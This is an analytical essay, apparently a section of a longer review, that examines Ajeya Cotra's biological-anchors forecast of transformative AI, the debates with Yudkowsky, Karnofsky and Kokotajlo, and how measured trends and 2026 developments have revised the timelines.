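Karnofsky replied that the report puts bounds on timelines rather than pinpointing a date. By the time a company can afford one very expensive route to TAI, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. Cotra had already written this, so she and Yudkowsky agreed that the method tends to give dates that are too late. She still treated her result as a rough central estimate because she thought opposing considerations, including a general burden of proof on anyone predicting TAI, roughly cancelled out this error.

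This kind of bound holds only if the compute-intensive route would work at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought something fairly close to it probably would, given decades to add new ideas and better training environments. Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm would displace deep learning by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, and he thought methods had changed faster before 2012 probably because none of them was making much progress.

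Kokotajlo accepted the bound and drew a stronger conclusion from it. He regarded the long-horizon anchor as a soft upper limit on the compute required, and thought the medium-horizon anchor probably was too. He thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods, whereas Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. If the medium-horizon anchor is close to a ceiling, the median requirement must be well below it, which makes the forecast date many years earlier.

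Karnofsky's defence therefore supports the calculation as an upper bound, but not as an estimate of when TAI will arrive. An upper bound is useful to readers who think TAI is centuries away, and Karnofsky says he had such readers in mind. But getting from that bound to a median of 2050 depends on Cotra's judgement that errors in opposite directions cancel, which biology cannot confirm.

### Always thirty years away

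Yudkowsky noticed that a forecast of 2050 made in 2020 fits a rule he attributes to the writer Charles Platt, that people always put strong AI thirty years in the future. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, for example, wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". Yudkowsky suspects that people settle on thirty years because it sounds reasonable, and that a model with enough adjustable inputs will end up producing that figure.

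Past forecasts fit the rule only loosely. Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of the Direct Approach, collected them and thought they fit well enough to treat the rule as a half-serious law. Karnofsky disagreed. When Barnett fitted a line to the data, it implied that a forecast made in 2020 should be more than thirty years out. The fit improved once he removed every forecast of a date after 2100, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead.

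Later results from the same family of models are harder to reconcile with Platt's law. Cotra's revised median in 2022 was 18 years away, and Davidson's in 2023 was 20. Cotra's original model can also give a forecast shorter than thirty years. Kokotajlo recalls going through her spreadsheet around the time she published it, changing each input to the value he thought most likely, and getting a median of about 2030.

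In the 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Using the spreadsheet forces forecasters to state what they disagree about, but it doesn't show which input is right.

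Past forecasts of "a few decades" may also have been reasonable. Karnofsky pointed out that if AGI arrives in the 2030s, someone who predicted in 2000 that it was thirty years away was about right. Platt's law gives reason to be suspicious of how people choose their inputs, but it has no bearing on whether those inputs are correct.

### Could old methods match GPT-2?

Researchers can check the essay's back-test more directly than its other parts. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two or three years, methods from before 2017 should have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice its computation. Methods from 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky found both implausible.

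Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments relevant to the GPT-2 case in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained modern transformers and older LSTM networks at a range of sizes and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gave a ratio of about 77.

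Their largest model had 29 million parameters and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, so the 77-fold figure relies on extrapolation. But two earlier estimates they cite, 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold, are also far above twofold. Yudkowsky was right about this test. If the compute needed halved every two and a half years, a 77-fold gain would take nearly 16 years, and a single change of architecture seems to have produced it.

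Cotra could reply that her rate was meant as an average over decades, in which one large jump makes up for several quiet years. The experiments raise a deeper problem, which is that the size of the jump depends on the amount of computation used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers was worth about a 350-fold increase in computation. Because the gain varies with scale, no single exchange rate between better algorithms and more hardware holds at every scale, which was also the reviewer's complaint about Davidson's model.

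At the same time, the finding supports Shulman's view that computation drives progress. The transformer's advantage is modest in small training runs and grows with the amount of computation, so much of what looks like steady algorithmic improvement may come from companies spending more on computation each year. Mark Xu had suggested a mechanism for this in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. In his account, each method improves with computation until it stalls, and a new method helps mainly because it keeps improving past that point.

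Christiano described a comparison of chess programs that is consistent with this. With a modern program, a competitor could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware had therefore contributed much more than software to reaching the 1995 level of play. Software had contributed more to reaching the 2015 level, because no affordable amount of computation would bring the old program up to that standard.

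Anyone forecasting AGI needs to know how much compute it would take for today's methods to reach a level of performance well beyond what they have achieved. A rate of improvement measured at past levels can be too high or too low by a large factor when applied to that higher level.

### Two predictions in the essay

Yudkowsky doubted that Cotra's route to AGI would work at all, because he suspected that if someone scaled the exact GPT architecture up to her brain-sized network, its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what one might expect of GPT-4. Later events can test this suspicion.

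Nobody has run that experiment. Cotra's network would have about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3. The remark also set no definite standard, because GPT-4 didn't exist in 2021. Developers have since built models far more capable than GPT-4 by continuing to train large transformers, which counts heavily against the idea that the general approach was about to stall. But they also changed their training methods, notably by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, so the literal claim about the exact architecture remains untested.

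His second remark was about mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. He gave it as an example of an advance that could upset Cotra's calculation, but said he didn't expect it to go anywhere and wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising. Contrary to his expectation, it has since become common in leading language models.

It also undermined the calculation less than he had imagined. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on the research literature, put its gain at a factor of about two. Cotra's model allows for a gain of that size every two to three and a half years. The transformer would have been a much better example, but by 2021 it was already among the methods Cotra was extrapolating from.

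### Did the report mislead its funder?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky criticized the calculation's influence in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken views on timelines and on the risk of catastrophe, that these views had controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main evidence was that its staff had told him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the outlook Cotra's report represented. He invited people to prove him wrong by showing that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funds before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

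Karnofsky answered that in 2021 he had put the chance of TAI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now thought TAI more likely than not by about 2031, and accepted that his earlier view might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he denied that the 2060 median had determined what Open Philanthropy did. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent considerable time asking what it should fund if TAI were only ten, five or three years away, and he said a 10% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action.

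Others who had dealt with Open Philanthropy gave similar accounts. One agreed that its view in about 2020 amounted to a median forecast of roughly 30 years away, but remembered a staff member refusing to tell grantees what he believed so that they wouldn't change their opinions to match his. Another, who had worked on Davidson's takeoff model, said the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. This is some evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't wait for public opinion to shift before backing work that pointed to earlier dates.

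Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that researchers know what their funders want to hear without being told, and that a funder who considers AGI distant will get papers that do more harm than good. He had warned in 2021 that a long report full of alternative calculations would gain authority from its length even if every calculation rested on the same mistake. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt defended such reports as earnest attempts to reason in public, where others could engage with them. Yudkowsky replied that the writers had been earnest but had reached absurd and "ultimately self-serving" beliefs.

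He had also made the same charge against effective altruists in Oxford, but the evidence is against him there. In a reply to the same post, Toby Ord reported the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people gave median dates for AGI ranging from 2024 to 2079, and the median of these was 2034.

Some participants questioned whether Cotra's forecast had done worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than giving a wrong calculation. Barnett argued that nothing had yet falsified Cotra's date, because she was forecasting AI that could speed up economic growth tenfold, and his own median for that was about 2045. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that an AGI date around 2050 was no longer plausible.

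Nobody in the discussion listed grants that Open Philanthropy had made or refused because of the 2050 date. Yudkowsky relied on remembered conversations, and much of the opposing testimony came from people defending their own record or that of colleagues. The report's effect on its readers was also mixed. Karnofsky said it had lengthened his timelines, while Kokotajlo used it to argue for AGI around 2030. Karnofsky's median, at about 40 years, was later than Cotra's, so her report can't fully explain Open Philanthropy's long timelines.

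## How have the forecasts compared with what happened?

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, two years after finishing the report. She put the probability of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040.

Her main reason was that she had come to think a less capable system could qualify as TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If AI that can do this work speeds up the field tenfold, the field would get from there to an AI scientist in one year instead of ten.

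The lower bar also weakened her case for long effective horizons. She had most expected slow feedback to be necessary for teaching a model to learn new skills, and she still saw little sign that anyone could cheaply train a model to learn them as fast as a person does. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need that ability, because it could train on huge amounts of existing code. She therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. By her formula, training it would take about 6 × 10^30 FLOP.

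She also came to expect spending to grow and algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed, because useful AI would attract investment and help with research. And she corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. That correction alone equals two to three years of progress at the growth rates she had projected for the years after 2025.

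Cotra thought some of the evidence pointed to a later arrival. Three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she wrote that she was surprised companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models. She also took DeepMind's Chinchilla results to mean that a brain-sized network would need more training data than she had thought. One commenter objected that the old training method still worked, so finding a better one could only make AI cheaper. The objection is correct for any fixed level of performance. Cotra's interpretation makes sense only if the size of the brain determines the size of the network.

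Her model was furthest off on the rate of algorithmic progress. Her list of reasons didn't include a faster measured rate, although a reader asked her about newer estimates that efficiency was doubling every year.

### Which inputs were wrong

TAI has not arrived, so nobody can score the forecast dates yet, but we now have several years of data on the trends behind them. In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with this data in a retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's measurements and John Crox's 2025 re-run of Davidson's model.

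| Input | Growth per year in Cotra's model | Growth per year as measured by Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest training run | about 3× until 2025, then 1.4× | about 2.5× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Length of training runs | none | runs became longer |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× | about 3× |

Alexander thought Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices, and the record up to 2025 supports him. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, cost about $400 million. Her forecast that spending would double every two years after 2025 looks much less accurate. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in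 the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. These totals include the cost of experiments and of serving customers, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of one training run, but they are hard to reconcile with Cotra's forecast.

The error on algorithms was much larger. The image-classifier study that Cotra relied on implied growth of about 1.7-fold a year, which was already too low, and she adjusted it downwards. Alexander points to later research suggesting that progress is faster on harder problems. Researchers had already made the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, and there was more left to gain at the frontier.

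Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox puts yearly growth at 2.5-fold in Davidson's model and about 12-fold in reality. Both base their figures for actual growth on a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Alexander multiplies this by 3.6 for growth in physical computation, while Crox starts from an estimate that physical computation grows four- to fivefold a year.

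The two forecast figures probably differ because they cover different periods. Crox's 2.5 is for Davidson's default settings before investors "wake up". Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 3.5-fold a year on average from 2020 to 2030, because spending rises steeply at first, but only about 2.4-fold a year after 2025.

Small differences in these rates have a large effect on the date. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run. Effective compute would grow by that much in about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic rate shortens the 22 years to 13. An error in the biological anchor matters far less, because a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster rate.

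Most of the early criticism concerned the anchors, but Nostalgebraist remarked in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it treated important rates as fixed numbers. If she had given the rate of algorithmic progress a wide distribution, the model would have assigned more probability to early dates.

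### Re-running Davidson's model

With its default settings, Davidson's simulation reaches full automation of the economy in 2040. When Crox re-ran it with Epoch AI's growth rates, the change in trends moved the date to late 2034.

Crox then re-estimated the requirement for AGI using existing models as the reference point. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024, which had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP to train, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of Davidson's 10^36. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox settled on 2030 after averaging over more aggressive and more conservative scenarios.

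Epoch AI's numbers account for only about half of the shift to 2030, although Alexander describes that date as the result of putting them into Davidson's model. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5%, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. His evidence included tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which late-2024 models matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task. Getting from such tests to a percentage of all research work requires a large extrapolation. The calculation also uses Davidson's six orders of magnitude, which nobody has measured.

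### Was the requirement ever tied to 2020?

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a criticism he hadn't seen before, from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph, and asked whether everyone had missed it. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that these comparisons have almost nothing to do with the learning algorithms of 2020, and that someone who made them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same number.

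The model treats the estimate as a requirement for 2020 methods and lowers it for each year of progress after that. If the comparison describes 2010 methods instead, the calculation omits ten years of progress. Those years would lower the requirement by a factor of 14 at Cotra's rate of about 1.3-fold a year, or nearly 60,000 at the measured rate of threefold a year. Correcting the algorithmic trend therefore makes the choice of base year far more important than it was in her original model.

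In the retrospective, Alexander also mistakenly argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because models can now do tasks that take people hours. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes at a set success rate. But Cotra's effective horizon length concerns feedback during training, and a system can learn from frequent feedback and still complete long tasks, as OpenAI's Dota system did. If anything, models that learned largely by predicting the next word now succeed at long tasks, which favours the shorter horizons that Cotra moved towards in 2022.

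### Faster progress in 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, continued to underestimate AI capabilities. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours (at a 50% success rate on software tasks), she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative, and she raised it to more than 100 hours by December.

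The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful. A project that takes months usually consists of smaller jobs, unlike an hour of debugging, which several people can't usefully share. An AI that reliably does two-week jobs might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up. The trend had also steepened. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

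In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence about the feedback loop that Davidson had modelled. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the faster improvement, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

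The size of the effect is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Even so, Alexander wrote in February that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects, and this was out of date by November.

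In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's simplest extrapolation assumes the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 model gave transformative AI only about a 10% chance of arriving by 2031.

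Growth in the world's supply of computation didn't speed up in the same way. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents matters more as AI takes over research, because it determines how many automated researchers a company can run.

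### Forecasting without the brain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, still uses effective compute in its forecasts but no longer bases them on comparisons with the brain. Its AI Futures Model simulates growth in computation and algorithms, including AI's contribution to research. The first milestone it forecasts is an Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

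The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. This method requires a judgment about what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, which isn't obvious. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo reduced his figure from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That was one of several changes that moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

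In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue as its models improve, up to the level they guess would correspond to an Automated Coder. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times and the speed-up from an Automated Coder at 20 times. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone falls in May 2028.

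The revenue, coding and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat reassuring. But they had chosen the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. After taking other considerations into account, their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

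METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a stricter bar than AGI.

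This group based its forecast on measurements of AI instead of the brain but, like Cotra, underestimated how fast AI would progress. It noticed the error within months because its forecast, unlike Cotra's figure for the brain, could be checked against the performance of new models.

### If growth in computation slows

All these dates depend on inputs continuing to grow quickly, and companies can't multiply their spending indefinitely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also use computation. Because new ideas become harder to find, steady algorithmic progress requires ever larger experiments. Both sources of improvement therefore grow in proportion to computation:

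**Future growth rate of time horizon = future growth rate of compute × (past growth rate of time horizon / past growth rate of compute)**

If computation grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. To test part of this, Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within two families that each keep the same training methods, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with computation at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

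They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028. On those projections, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on that trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

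The starting point of this projection is already out of date. Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, a little under four doublings short of a working month (about 170 hours). If time horizons keep doubling every three and a half to four months, models will reach a one-month horizon in the first half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

The paper also assumes that computation, not the work of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out AI researchers continuing to improve algorithms rapidly on a fixed supply of chips. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research, which is evidence against the assumption. But those AI researchers had a growing supply of chips to experiment with, so it is unclear how much they could achieve if the supply stopped growing.
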